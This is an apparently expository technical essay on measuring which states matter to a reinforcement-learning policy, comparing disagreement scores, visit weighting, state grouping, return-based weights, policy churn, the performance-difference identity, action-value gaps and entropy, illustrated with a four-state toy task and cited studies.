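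Stork and colleagues conclude that the correlation is highest over states that both agents have observed. That is true for the pendulum, and in both tasks when they compare each agent only with the best one. When they compare all pairs of agents in the maze, however, the correlation is 0.72 over one agent's states and 0.62 over the states both have observed.

The paper also doesn't make clear what the "both" set contains. It defines the set as "the observed states of both compared agents", which could mean the states that both agents observed or the states that either one observed. The conclusion relies on the first meaning. But Stork and colleagues write elsewhere that this set leaves the maze agents with fewer unobserved states, whereas a set of shared states would leave none. The figure of 0.62 may therefore not measure how well a strict filter works.

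Pairs of agents that both get stuck early raise the maze correlations, even if no particular decision explains the agents' results. Both agents have seen few squares, so they can differ in only a few, and their ranks are also likely to be similar. A high correlation also gives no direct information about individual states, since it is based on comparing whole policies.

### Filtering, weighting and grouping states

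The simplest remedy is to compare two policies only in states that both enter. In the four-state task, all four policies enter J, and P4's disagreement there accounts for half of the weight, so J keeps its score of 50. Only P1 and P3 enter L, and P3 goes back, so L scores 100. P1 never enters R and no policy enters U, so neither state gets a score.

The table compares this filter with two other remedies, which are explained below it.

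| State | Original score | Both policies enter the state | Weighted by P1's visits | L and R grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| L | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| R | 50 | none | 0 | 100 |
| U | 100 | none | 0 | none |

The filter removes U and puts L above J, which is a clear improvement for explaining why P1 beats P3. It doesn't identify J as a free-choice state, because P4 does enter J and turn the other way. L's score of 100 also depends on a single policy, and with one disagreement out of one, the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

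With the filter, the formula has to divide the score by the weight of the policies that enter the state, not by the weight of all comparison policies. Otherwise L would score 50, as if P4 had gone to L and agreed with P1 there.

More seriously, the filter can remove states that only good policies reach. Suppose going forward in L led to one more decision, and P1 had to choose correctly there to earn its 10. P3 goes back in L, so only P1 would face the new decision, and the new state would have no score, however important the decision was. In the maze, few agents reach the upper squares, and those that do are among the best. If they all tie with the reference, their weights are zero and the score is undefined. Such states should be reported as having no score, because a zero would suggest that the decision doesn't matter.

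Another option is to keep every state but weight it by visit frequency. Schaul and colleagues do this when they average disagreement over states:

average disagreement = Σₛ d(s) × W(s)

Here W(s) is the disagreement between two policies in state s, and d(s) is the share of the total weight given to that state. Options for d include the states met in training, the states that one fixed policy visits, and equal weight for all states. A tester can score individual states by multiplying each state's disagreement score by its visit frequency. With P1's visit frequencies, J and L stay at 50, while R and U fall to 0. Averaging the frequencies across all four policies instead gives J 50, L and R 25 each, and U 0.

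Some evidence supports using visit frequency as a guide. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies a related problem, in which an agent can learn the rewards of only a limited number of states. In the Atari game Breakout, choosing frequently visited states worked better than choosing at random, because the frequently visited states included more of those that earn points. But in two gridworlds with traps that can end an episode early, the best choices also included states that helped the agent avoid them.

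Weighting by visit frequency can understate the importance of rare, dangerous states. If an emergency arises in one episode out of 1,000 and every comparison policy handles it differently from the reference, its disagreement score is 100 but its weighted score is only 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. A routine state that comes up once per episode and has a disagreement score of 1 would score ten times higher, even if a wrong action in the emergency could destroy the robot and one in the routine state would only delay it by a second. The better a policy becomes at avoiding emergencies, the less weight they receive. An estimate of expected harm should combine visit frequency with the harm a wrong action would cause, which the disagreement score doesn't measure.

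State abstraction instead handles scarce visits by grouping similar states so that they share one score. L and R can be grouped because they offer the same choice. The group's score then uses each policy's action in whichever of the two states it enters. P1 and P2 go forward there and earn 10, while P3 and P4 go back and earn 0. The group scores 100, and the action taken in it corresponds to the return for all four policies, which was not true of L or R alone.

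Grouping states is almost unavoidable in a task like the pendulum, where the agents' runs contained about 30 million distinct states and two agents will rarely enter exactly the same one. A tester could divide the pole's angle and speed into ranges and treat each combination as a single state. Wider ranges would give each group more visits but might combine situations that require opposite actions.

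L and R are easy to group because the rules of the task are known. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede and colleagues) uses an abstraction that groups states with the same best action, but a tester who already knew the best action everywhere would have little need for a disagreement score. Learning the groups from a policy's own experience brings back the key-and-door problem. Grouping states by position works for an agent that always has the key by the time it nears the door. If a comparison policy arrives without the key, the same group combines two situations that need different actions.

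A safe grouping of states has to preserve rewards and transitions for every policy being compared, including those that take unusual routes. Suau and colleagues note that computing such a grouping is usually intractable, so in a large task the tester has to use an approximate one and check by hand whether the states in a high-scoring group belong together.

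## The choice of reference policy, comparison policies and weights

Leaving out unvisited states removes some of the noise from the disagreement score, but the score still depends on which policies a researcher has. Suppose someone trains three more policies for the four-state task, and all three are identical to P4. The scores change even though the task and the reference policy, P1, stay the same. If the new policies are identical to P3 instead, the scores change in the opposite direction.

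| State | Original comparison set | Three more copies of P4 | Three more copies of P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| L | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| R | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| U | 100 | 100 | 100 |

P2 ties with P1 and has no weight. The remaining five policies are weighted equally, at 20 points each. J looks four times as important as L in one column and a quarter as important in the other, although J is a free-choice state throughout and going back in L always loses 10.

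If the score counts only the policies that enter a state, L scores 100 in all three columns, because P3 and its copies are the only comparison policies that enter it. J's score still varies between 20 and 80.

Real comparison sets can be lopsided in the same way. If 20 policies come from one training method and two from another, the score will mostly reflect how the first method's policies differ from the reference. Including many versions of one policy, saved at different points in training, has a similar effect.

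### Swapping one good policy for another

Replacing P1 with the equally good P2 as the reference leaves the original scores at 50, 50, 50 and 100 but changes their causes. L's 50 used to come from P3's mistake there. With P2 as the reference, it comes from P4, which would correctly go forward in L, whereas P2 would go back.

The difference appears when the score counts only states that both policies enter. With P1 as the reference, L scores 100. Switching to P2 gives R a score of 100 and leaves L without one, while J stays at 50. Each result is a reasonable explanation of why that reference policy succeeds, but neither describes the whole task.

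Stork and colleagues' maze map has the same limitation. The other first-placed agent acts differently at (4,3) and (5,5), so using it as the reference could change those squares' scores.

### The maze with and without the failures

Stork and colleagues scored the squares of the maze twice, first using only the agents that reach the goal and then using all 43. With only the successful agents, six squares scored 100, two scored 50 and the rest scored 0. With all 43, the scores ranged from 3 to 85, and twelve squares scored above 50. Only eight squares had scored above 0 the first time, so at least four rose from 0 to more than 50.

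The values in the first version are what one would expect if every score came from two equally weighted comparison agents. If so, adding a third agent with the same weight could have changed any square's score by up to 33 points.

The second fork scored twice as high as the first with both sets of agents. For most other squares, though, the first map shows only where slightly worse routes to the goal depart from the best one, while the second also shows all the ways of never reaching it. Stork and colleagues conclude that importance is "highly dependent on the underlying set of agents" and on the environment.

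### What the rank weight does

Against a reference of rank 1, the weight of a policy of rank r is

w = (r − 1)/(r + 1) = 1 − 2/(r + 1)

The weight rises quickly with rank and then levels off, so it separates the best few policies from the rest but hardly distinguishes mediocre policies from terrible ones. Among the 3,648 pendulum agents, the one ranked 1,000th would get a weight of 0.998 and the one ranked 3,500th would get 0.999, even though the lower-ranked agent apparently drives straight into the edge of its track.

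Poor policies therefore have most of the weight in the score, mainly because there are so many of them. If the 41 maze agents below the two winners held ranks 2 to 42, those ranked 10th or lower would have 85% of the total weight, compared with 80% if every agent counted equally. In a large comparison set, the weighted score is close to an unweighted count of the policies that disagree.

Ranks also hide the size of the differences in return. A policy in second place gets 0.33 whether it earns 1% less than the reference or loses everything. The obvious alternative is to weight each policy by how much less it earns than the reference:

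w = G₀ − Gᵢ

Here G₀ is the reference policy's return and Gᵢ is the comparison policy's. In the original four-state task, P3 and P4 both earn 10 less than P1, so the scores are the same with either weight. The table shows what happens after two changes to the rewards in R.

| Reward changed in R | Weight | J | L | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward earns 9.9 instead of 10 | rank | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 75 |
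| Forward earns 9.9 instead of 10 | return | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 99.5 |
| Back earns −990 instead of 0 | rank | 60 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Back earns −990 instead of 0 | return | 99 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The first change makes P2 slightly worse than P1. With rank weights, P2 drops to second place and its disagreements start to count, so a loss of 0.1 moves every score by at least 12 points. The scores change much less with return weights.

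They do worse after the second change, which makes P4's failure 100 times as bad as P3's. P4 now has 99% of the weight, so J scores 99 because P4 turns right there, and L scores only 1. R also scores 1, although a wrong action there now loses 1,000. P1 would make the same mistake in R as P4, so the score counts P4 as agreeing with the reference.

Capping the return differences would keep one disastrous policy from outweighing all the others, but the researcher would have to choose the cap. Both kinds of weight also compare whole policies, so they still credit each disagreement between two policies with the entire difference in return.

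### When every policy has learned the right action

A vital state can score close to 0 if nearly every policy has learned the right action there, as happened with the start square of the maze.

Pouget and colleagues found signs of the same problem in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. They compared a good policy, which scored the maximum of 200, with a poor one that scored 97 because they had stopped its training early. They ranked the states by applying their default-action method to the good policy.

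The two policies agreed on about 80% of actions in the most important 10% of states and on about 64% overall. They therefore disagreed on about 20% of actions in those important states and about 38% in the rest. Ranking states by how often these two policies disagree would tend to put the important ones near the bottom.

Most of the differences between the two policies are in lower-ranked states. Pouget and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy learns to act well in the most important states early in training. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of policies in one task. The percentages also count states without measuring how much each disagreement affects reward, so the remaining 20% of disagreements in the top states could still account for much of the poor policy's lost reward.

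The two policies disagreed greatly in the most common 10% of states. Multiplying disagreement by visit frequency would rank these states still higher in importance, although the good policy's critical decisions come when the pole is close to falling.

Adding beginner policies to the comparison set would help, since some of them still make the basic mistakes. But then the scores depend on how many beginner policies there are and how long they were trained. Scores reflect basic skills when the comparison uses early versions of a policy, and refinements when it uses late ones.

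### Disagreement that comes from training

Other disagreements have little or nothing to do with skill. In 2022, Schaul and colleagues measured policy churn and found that each update changed the agent's preferred action in about 10% of states. At that rate, an agent that makes 10 million updates will change its preferred action about a million times per state.

To explain how such an agent can still play well, they define the null space of a policy, the set of all policies that have the same value as that policy in every state. Its diameter is the largest disagreement between any two of these policies. In the four-state task, one policy turns left at J and would go forward everywhere else. Its null space has one other member, which turns right at J. The two policies disagree in one state out of four, so the diameter is 0.25 if all states count equally.

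Null spaces in video games can be much larger. A player's buttons may do nothing while the character is falling, and moving up then left may lead to the same place as moving left then up.

In Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly, the agent's policy kept changing after it had mastered the game, mostly in states where the best two actions were equally good. A score based on disagreement between late versions of such an agent would therefore highlight states where the choice between the best two actions doesn't matter.

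The zero weight for ties cancels this kind of noise only if the policies' measured returns are exactly equal. Suppose a researcher saves ten equally good versions of a policy and tests each on a limited number of episodes. Luck will usually give them slightly different average returns. If the ten policies are ranked from 1 to 10, the nine comparison policies would get weights from 0.33 to 0.82 despite being no better or worse than the reference. Weights based on returns would be small, but the score divides by their total, so small differences can still produce scores of 0 or 100.

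Schaul and colleagues mainly studied agents that learn action values. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) also found churn in three other popular training methods, PPO, TD3 and SAC. They measured churn as how much an update changes a network's outputs for states that were not in the training batch. PPO limits how much the policy can change in the states it is training on, but the policy can still change more in other states.

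Tang and Berseth's method, CHAIN, penalizes changes to outputs on a separate batch of states. It reduced churn and often raised returns. With networks four times the usual width, PPO's return on a simulated four-legged robot was about 3,014 without the penalty and about 4,917 with it. They also found more churn in larger PPO networks. The amount of disagreement in a comparison set can therefore depend on network size and on whether the training code includes such a penalty.

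Policies from separate training runs differ even when the method and settings are the same. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with an average over pairs of runs and over states:

inconsistency = average over pairs (i, j) of [average over states s of D(πᵢ(s), πⱼ(s))]

D measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. The states come from runs of the trained policies, so any state that none of them visits is left out.

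Their training method, QED, makes a policy's choices more random wherever its estimates of the action values are uncertain. A run has no access to other runs, so QED trains two value networks side by side and uses the difference between them as a proxy for how much separate runs would differ. Across 18 control tasks, QED needed somewhat more training data but reduced the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude without lowering performance, which suggests that much of the divergence was unnecessary for good performance.

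The theory behind QED also reveals a problem with recording only one action per policy. Hussing and colleagues consider policies that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the temperature α controls how random the choice is. They prove that if α is at least 1/κ times the largest difference between two runs' action values, for a constant κ, the divergence between the policies is at most 2κ.

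Suppose one run gives two actions the values 1 and 0, and another run gives them 0 and 1. With κ at 0.1, the temperature is 10, so the first policy chooses the first action 52.5% of the time and the second policy chooses it 47.5% of the time. The policies behave almost identically, but their most likely actions differ, so a disagreement score based only on those actions would be 1, a full disagreement. Schaul and colleagues' measure, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 0.05.

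Some differences that look like training noise do matter, though. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies that learned to put a peg into a hole and differed only in their random seed. Some turned the peg around by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed such precise timing that it tended to fail on a real robot.

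The researchers therefore chose among seeds by adding random errors to the policies' actions and measuring how often they still succeeded. This success rate correlated well with performance on the real robot. If two policies tie in simulation, rank weights give no weight to their disagreements, including the one over the dropped peg. Ranking the same policies by their success with random errors added would restore the weight on that disagreement.

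Policies that act randomly also disagree with themselves from one run to the next. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines a similar problem in language-model training, where researchers use a model's sampled answers to label problems by difficulty. It measures the similarity of two sets of labelled problems as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. With 32 samples, the similarity was 0.751 between models trained with different seeds, but only 0.798 between two tests of the same model.

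Converted into disagreement, these figures are 0.249 and 0.202, so testing one model twice reproduced about 81% of the apparent difference between seeds. With 128 samples, the share was about 74%, based on a single pair of seeds. The equivalent check for a disagreement score is to sample the reference policy's actions twice and compare the results. States where the two often differ need more samples before other policies' disagreements there are informative.

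### Choosing test cases with several policies

Betten and colleagues faced the same dependence on the comparison set when they looked for starting states that are hard for policies in general. They trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games, ranked them by return and assigned them alternately to two groups. They used one group to select the test cases and the other, with 20 policies, to check whether those cases were hard. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps.

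How well one policy represented the others varied greatly by game. In Space Invaders, test cases built from one policy's failures caused about 88% of the policies in the second group to fail. In Breakout, they caused only about 25% to fail, so most of the weaknesses they exposed were specific to that policy.

Betten and colleagues then used 15 policies to select from a pool of failures found by testing a single policy. This raised the failure rate in the second group by about 17 percentage points in Breakout and 6 in Space Invaders, compared with using one policy to select. Adding more policies helped less and less, partly because the highest possible difficulty score with m policies is (m − 1)/m, which rises only from 0.8 with five policies to 0.95 with 20. The computation required grows in proportion to m.

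Using more policies did not always make the result representative. When Betten and colleagues kept the 2,500 hardest test cases in Asterix, 95% of attempts by the second group of policies failed and a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes, so the tests mostly separated one unusual policy from the rest. The passes were spread almost evenly when they instead sorted the cases into types, by how varied and how confident the policies' behaviour was, and kept only the hardest case of each type.

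The result also depends on which policies are used, because a start scores zero if every policy fails from it. A start from which all 15 fail is left out, even if a better policy could survive it. The disagreement score similarly misses states where the reference and every comparison policy make the same mistake.

### Remedies and their limits

Using several reference policies avoids an arbitrary choice between equally good ones. One possible rule counts a comparison policy as disagreeing only if its action differs from that of every top-ranked policy that enters the state. In the four-state task, P1 turns left at J and P2 turns right, so P3 and P4 each match one of them and J scores 0. L and R both score 100 and U has no score, which makes this the first version of the disagreement score that gets all four states right.

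It succeeds because the comparison set includes a good policy for each route. Without P2, J would go back to 50. Adding many references creates the opposite risk. One of them may have made a poor choice and recovered from it, and the rule would then count that choice as correct. More references also don't help if they all learned the same shortcut.

Removing duplicates would undo the effect of the extra copies of P3 and P4, but researchers must first decide what counts as a duplicate. Stork and colleagues kept one agent for each set of visited squares. Suppose a fifth policy follows P4's path but would move back instead of forward if it were in L. Their rule would keep only one of the two. L scores 50 if P4 is kept and 100 if the fifth policy is kept, although neither ever enters L.

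Removing duplicates also discards information about how common a mistake is. If 1,000 agents get stuck on the same square, that may be evidence that the square is hard. One can instead keep all the policies but give each training run the same total weight, so that a run with many near-copies doesn't count for more than the others.

Resampling shows how much the scores depend on which policies are in the comparison set. The researcher draws many new sets of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores for each. If the policies come from a few training runs, it is better to draw whole runs than individual policies, because policies from the same run are related.

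If only P3 and P4 carry weight, a quarter of the draws contain P3 twice, a quarter contain P4 twice and half contain both. J's score is therefore 0, 50 or 100 depending on the draw, which shows that a score of 50 means very little here. But U scores 100 in every draw, so resampling makes this unreachable state look like the most reliable result. Resampling also can't add a route that no policy found. Using a separate evaluation group, as Betten and colleagues do, is a stricter check if there are enough policies to split and the two groups don't share training runs.

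Publishing the composition of the comparison set takes almost no effort. Stork and colleagues report the number of evolutionary runs, the number of agents before and after filtering, and the filtering rule. Readers would also need each policy's return, the run it came from, the stage of training at which the researchers saved it, and the rules for ties and weights. The most useful addition would be the table of actions, with a record of which states each policy entered. The table for the maze would have only 43 rows and 22 columns, and anyone could then recalculate the scores with a different reference or without the worst agents.

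## Weighing an action by the return it gains or loses

The disagreement score weights every disagreement between two policies by their full difference in quality, even if only one disagreement lowered the return. With action values, a researcher can work out how much each disagreement reduced the return and divide the difference in return among the states where it arose.

### Dividing a loss among states

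Suppose a new policy π′ takes over from an old policy π. The change in return is

return of π′ − return of π = Σₛ ρ′(s) × A(s, π′(s))

Here ρ′(s) is how often the new policy enters state s, and A(s, π′(s)) is the old policy's advantage for the new policy's action there. Each decision therefore contributes the return the old policy would gain or lose by making that decision once and then following its own choices again. If the task discounts rewards, ρ′ has to discount later visits by the same factor.

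Researchers usually credit this performance-difference identity to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Li, Bulitko and Greiner (2007), in *Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of it in a few lines. Let the new policy run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The old policy's advantage for each action is, on average, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Adding these up along the run gives

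[r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + …

Every value except V(s₀) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these values cancel. This leaves the total discounted reward minus V(s₀). The total discounted reward averages to the new policy's return, and V(s₀) averages to the old policy's return. Grouping the steps by state then gives the identity.

In the four-state task, P4 earns 10 less than P1. P4 turns right at J. If P1 turned right there once, it would then go back in R and earn 0 instead of 10, so the turn has an advantage of −10. In R, P4 goes back, as P1 would, so that action has an advantage of 0. By the identity, the whole loss of 10 comes from the action at J.

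The sum is correct, but J is a free-choice state and P4's actual mistake is in R. The mistake doesn't show up because P1 would make it too. The table repeats the calculation with two other reference policies, P2 and a perfect policy that goes forward in L, R and U.

| Policy | Against P1 | Against P2 | Against a perfect policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | – | J −10, L +10 | no loss |
| P2 | J −10, R +10 | – | no loss |
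| P3 | L −10 | J −10 | L −10 |
| P4 | J −10 | R −10 | R −10 |

U is not in the table because a disagreement loses no return in a state that the new policy never enters. A disagreement also loses no return if the two actions are equally good, so J is absent from the last column. That column shows losses at L and R, where P3 and P4 make mistakes. The disagreement score singled out L and R only after it used several reference policies, one for each route.

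P1 and P2 get the same return because the effects of their disagreements cancel out. Relative to P1, P2 loses 10 by turning right and gains 10 by going forward in R. The disagreement score misses both effects because it gives P2 no weight when its return equals P1's.

The formula has to use the new policy's visits. Kakade and Langford also study a version that uses the old policy's visits, which they call the policy advantage. A researcher can calculate it before running the new policy. For P2 against P1, it would add −10 for turning right at J and −10 for going back in L, giving −20, although the true difference is 0.

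Kakade and Langford show that the policy advantage is accurate for small changes. Suppose P1 takes P2's action with probability α at each step. Its expected return is then 10(1 − α)² from going left and forward plus 10α² from going right and forward, which equals 10 − 20α + 20α². For a small α, the loss is close to 20α, as the policy advantage predicts. At α = 1, the policy is P2 and the return is 10 again.

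Weighting by visits is suitable for showing where a policy lost reward, but it is a poor guide to what the policy should learn next. Kakade and Langford point out that improving a policy in rarely visited states hardly changes its return, even if the agent needs those improvements to do well. In one of their examples, an agent initially spends 20% of its time in a certain state. As it learns to stay elsewhere, that share drops as low as one in ten million, which leaves the agent almost no chance to learn what to do there.

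### Gaps between action values

The identity needs two policies. Many researchers want to score a state for a single policy, and they do so by measuring how much the choice of action could change the return. The most common formula is the action-value gap between the best action and the worst:

gap(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used this gap to decide when a trained agent should advise one that is still learning. The teacher can give advice only a fixed number of times, so it waits for states where the gap exceeds a threshold. They took the formula from Clouse, who had used it to estimate a learner's confidence, but they compute it from the trained teacher's values instead.

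In another version of the method, the learner announces its next action, and the teacher gives advice only if the gap is large and the action differs from the one the teacher would choose. This is a kind of disagreement score, but the weight comes from the state instead of the ranks of whole policies.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one:

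gap(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over all actions

The best-minus-average gap is the expected return lost by acting at random once. It can rank states very differently from the best-minus-worst gap when there are many actions. Suppose nine of a state's ten actions earn 10 and one earns 0, so an agent loses return only by making one particular mistake. The best action beats the worst by 10 but beats the average by only 1. If one action earns 10 and the other nine earn 0, almost any careless agent will lose return. The best-minus-worst gap is still 10, but the best-minus-average gap rises to 9.

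Huang and colleagues also propose a score that needs no action values. It is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A state counts as critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, for example, also uses low entropy to choose the states where its alternative episodes begin.

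### Weighted mistakes and counted mistakes

Some training methods treat a policy as a classifier. They collect states, label each with the correct action, and train a network to predict the labels. Li, Bulitko and Greiner show how misleading the obvious measure of success, the share of states the network gets right, can be. In their example, someone buying a car to resell chooses the engine's condition, then the size, then the colour, which makes seven decision states.

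| Policy | Engine | Size | Colour | States correct | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | good | large | white | 100% | 1,030 |
| A | poor | large | white | 86% | 30 |
| B | good | small | black | 14% | 1,000 |

Policy A is wrong only about the engine, but that costs 1,000. Policy B is wrong everywhere else and loses just 30.

Li and colleagues therefore weight each mistake by the gap between the two actions, assuming optimal play afterwards. (They consider only tasks with two actions per state.) From the performance-difference identity, with the optimal policy as the old policy, they derive

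loss of π = Σₛ ρ(s) × gap(s) × [1 if π errs in s, otherwise 0]

The visit frequencies ρ(s) depend on the policy still being learned, so they are unknown during training. Li and colleagues replace each one with its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), which gives an upper bound on the loss. If the gaps of the states where the policy errs add up to less than a fraction ε of the sum of all gaps, the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ) times that sum.

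Making mistakes in only a small share of states does not limit the loss in this way. Li and colleagues prove this with a task in which the agent is in one special state at nearly every step, whatever it does, and the correct action there brings a far larger reward than in any other state. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 states, γ is 0.9, and the agent is in the special state 90% of the time. The correct action has a reward of 1,000 in that state and 1 in the others, and wrong actions have no reward. The optimal return is 10 × (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1) = 9,001. A policy that errs only in the special state is right in 99% of states but has a return of 1. Making the special state more frequent and its reward larger brings the loss arbitrarily close to the upper bound.

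The proof does not show that weighting by gaps always produces a better policy. The method treats all states as if they were visited equally often, so a large gap counts in full even in an unreachable state. A network with limited capacity could get U right at the expense of L. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the visit frequencies to tighten the bound.

### Who acts after the decision

An action's value depends on what happens after it, so any gap between action values assumes a policy for the steps that follow. Li and colleagues assume optimal play when the optimal action values are available. For an agent that is still learning, they use the current policy's values, since those are the ones it can estimate.

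At J, the gap is 0 if play continues optimally and 10 if it continues under P1, because P1 takes the wrong action in R.

| State | Gap, optimal continuation | Gap, P1 continues | P1's gap × P1's visits | Entropy of P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| L | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

This is why the tester and the person explaining P1 disagreed about J. A gap calculated with optimal continuation describes the task and is the same for every policy, while one calculated with P1 continuing describes P1. Reporting only "the gap at J" is therefore ambiguous, and papers that use gaps don't always state the continuation policy prominently.

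Neither kind of gap accounts for whether the policy enters the state, so U scores 10 on both. Multiplying by P1's visits reduces the scores of R and U to zero. The entropy column is useless here because P1 always takes the same action in a given state, which makes every state look equally critical.

### Showing people the high-gap states

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the best-minus-worst gap to make short videos of an agent's behaviour. The algorithm runs the agent 50 times, computes the gap in every state from the agent's action values, and keeps the five states with the largest gaps. Each becomes a clip of 40 consecutive states, so the viewer can see what happened before and after the decision. At least 50 states must pass between clips.

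The videos showed three agents playing a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online watched videos of two agents at a time and chose which one should play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Each person compared every pair of agents with three kinds of video: the high-gap clips, clips from random moments, and clips from the start of play. None of the videos showed the score.

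The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with the high-gap clips as with the opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random ones. (If people chose correctly 70% of the time with random clips, they would do so about 85% of the time with high-gap clips.) The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. The opening clips misled people about the 200- and 2,000-episode agents, perhaps because the better agent took more risks early in the game.

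The largest gaps can all come from similar situations, such as a ghost closing in. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a second version in which a new clip can replace only the most similar clip already in the video. In an experiment with 48 people, the second version raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2 over the original for the most closely matched pair of agents, but made no significant difference for the other pairs. Compared with random clips, the original raised the odds by a factor of 3.06 and the second version by a factor of 5.15.

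These experiments are good evidence that high-gap moments help people judge an agent, but weaker evidence that those moments contain the decisions that matter most, since a clip can be informative just because it shows a skill. Many participants cited the agent's skills when explaining their choices, such as luring ghosts and then eating them. With the 400- and 2,000-episode agents, participants chose better after high-gap clips than after random ones but felt no more confident, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose.

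Huang and colleagues tested what people conclude from such states by showing 72 people examples from the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Some saw a set of critical states in which the agent acted correctly. Others saw a set that lacked one critical state, included a harmless one, or showed a wrong action. A final group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games.

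A wrong action sharply reduced people's trust in the agent, but a missing or extra critical state had no significant effect. Even after seeing the agent act correctly in similar positions, almost half of the participants wanted to take control when the ball was close. The researchers assembled the sets of critical states by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether entropy or action values can identify the right states.

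### How gaps and entropy go wrong

All of this depends on accurate action values, but the estimates are often least accurate for the actions that matter most to the gap. A good policy rarely takes the worst action in a state, so it has little experience of the consequences. Amir and Amir suspected that their less-trained agents had less accurate values and therefore produced less useful videos.

An error in a policy's estimates for a state it doesn't enter can spread to a state it does. Suppose P1 goes back in R because it wrongly estimates that this earns 10. If it computes the value of turning right at J from its estimates in R, it will get 10, the same as for turning left. Its estimated gap at J is then 0, although the true gap when P1 continues is 10. The mistake that makes J dangerous for P1 also makes this estimate wrong.

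Random errors in the value estimates also create gaps between equally good actions. If four actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-minus-worst gap averages 2.06. With 18 actions, it averages 3.64. A state where the choice doesn't matter can therefore outrank one with a real but small gap, especially if the first state offers more actions. Estimating the values with several separately trained networks would show which gaps are larger than the errors.

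The gaps also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every gap by 100 without changing which states matter. This doesn't affect the ranking of one agent's states, but it makes a threshold from one task meaningless in another. Torrey and Taylor found that even on the same task, each teacher had its own range of gaps. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents to avoid relying on just one. With raw gaps, the agent with the largest estimates would dominate the combined score. Converting each agent's gaps to ranks first would avoid this.

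The best-minus-worst gap can also reflect an action that no sensible policy would take. If every state of the four-state task had a third action, a self-destruct button with a return of −1,000, J and L would both have a gap of 1,010 under optimal continuation. The gap would no longer distinguish J, where the original two actions are equally good, from L, where they are not. Comparing the best action with the average hardly helps, since J gets 337 and L gets 340. Amir and Amir mention this limitation for tasks with many possible actions.

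Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score is for. A safety tester may want to know that every state has such a button, because a faulty policy might press it. Someone comparing competent policies would do better to include only actions that at least one of them takes, but the score then depends again on which policies are compared.

Entropy doesn't require action values, but it measures only how concentrated the policy's action probabilities are, and a policy can put nearly all its probability on one action even when the choice doesn't affect the return. A badly trained policy may also act almost at random in a state where one action is fatal, and the high entropy would then make that state seem unimportant.

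Huang and colleagues reduce the first problem by training their policies to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible. Training then favors decisive action only where the choice affects the return. Ideally, the action probabilities follow the same exp(Q/α) rule as in Hussing and colleagues' analysis, so entropy depends on both the gap and the temperature α. With two actions and a gap of 10, the entropy is 84% of its maximum if α is 10, and less than 0.1% if α is 1. When α is 1, a gap of 100 also gives almost zero entropy, so the score could not distinguish a serious decision from one ten times as serious.

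Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy even with this kind of training. A policy can raise its entropy without changing its behaviour. For instance, if the simulator caps steering commands at a limit, the policy can vary its commands beyond that limit without affecting the steering. Entropy is still a popular score for language-model agents, for which action values are harder to get.

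### Exact gaps from a model of the environment

A tester with a complete model of the task doesn't need to estimate values from experience. Pranger and colleagues calculate the exact gaps in the probability of staying safe, initially assuming that play continues as safely as possible. For each state, they keep an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of that probability. The optimistic estimate assumes the policy takes the safest action wherever the tester hasn't yet looked, and the pessimistic estimate assumes it takes the most dangerous one.

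If the pessimistic estimate meets the safety requirement, the policy is safe from that state, whatever it does in the states not yet checked. If the optimistic estimate falls short, the policy is unsafe from that state. The two estimates move closer together each time the tester looks up more of the policy's actions, and testing can stop when they are nearly equal.

Pranger and colleagues also describe a version for rewards, which the four-state task can illustrate. In the first round, J has a gap of 0 and the other states have gaps of 10. The tester looks up P1's actions in those other states and finds that it goes forward in L, back in R and forward in U. With those actions fixed, turning right at J leads to a return of 0, so J's gap rises to 10 in the second round. The tester then looks up J, finds that P1 turns left, and now knows P1's return from every state.

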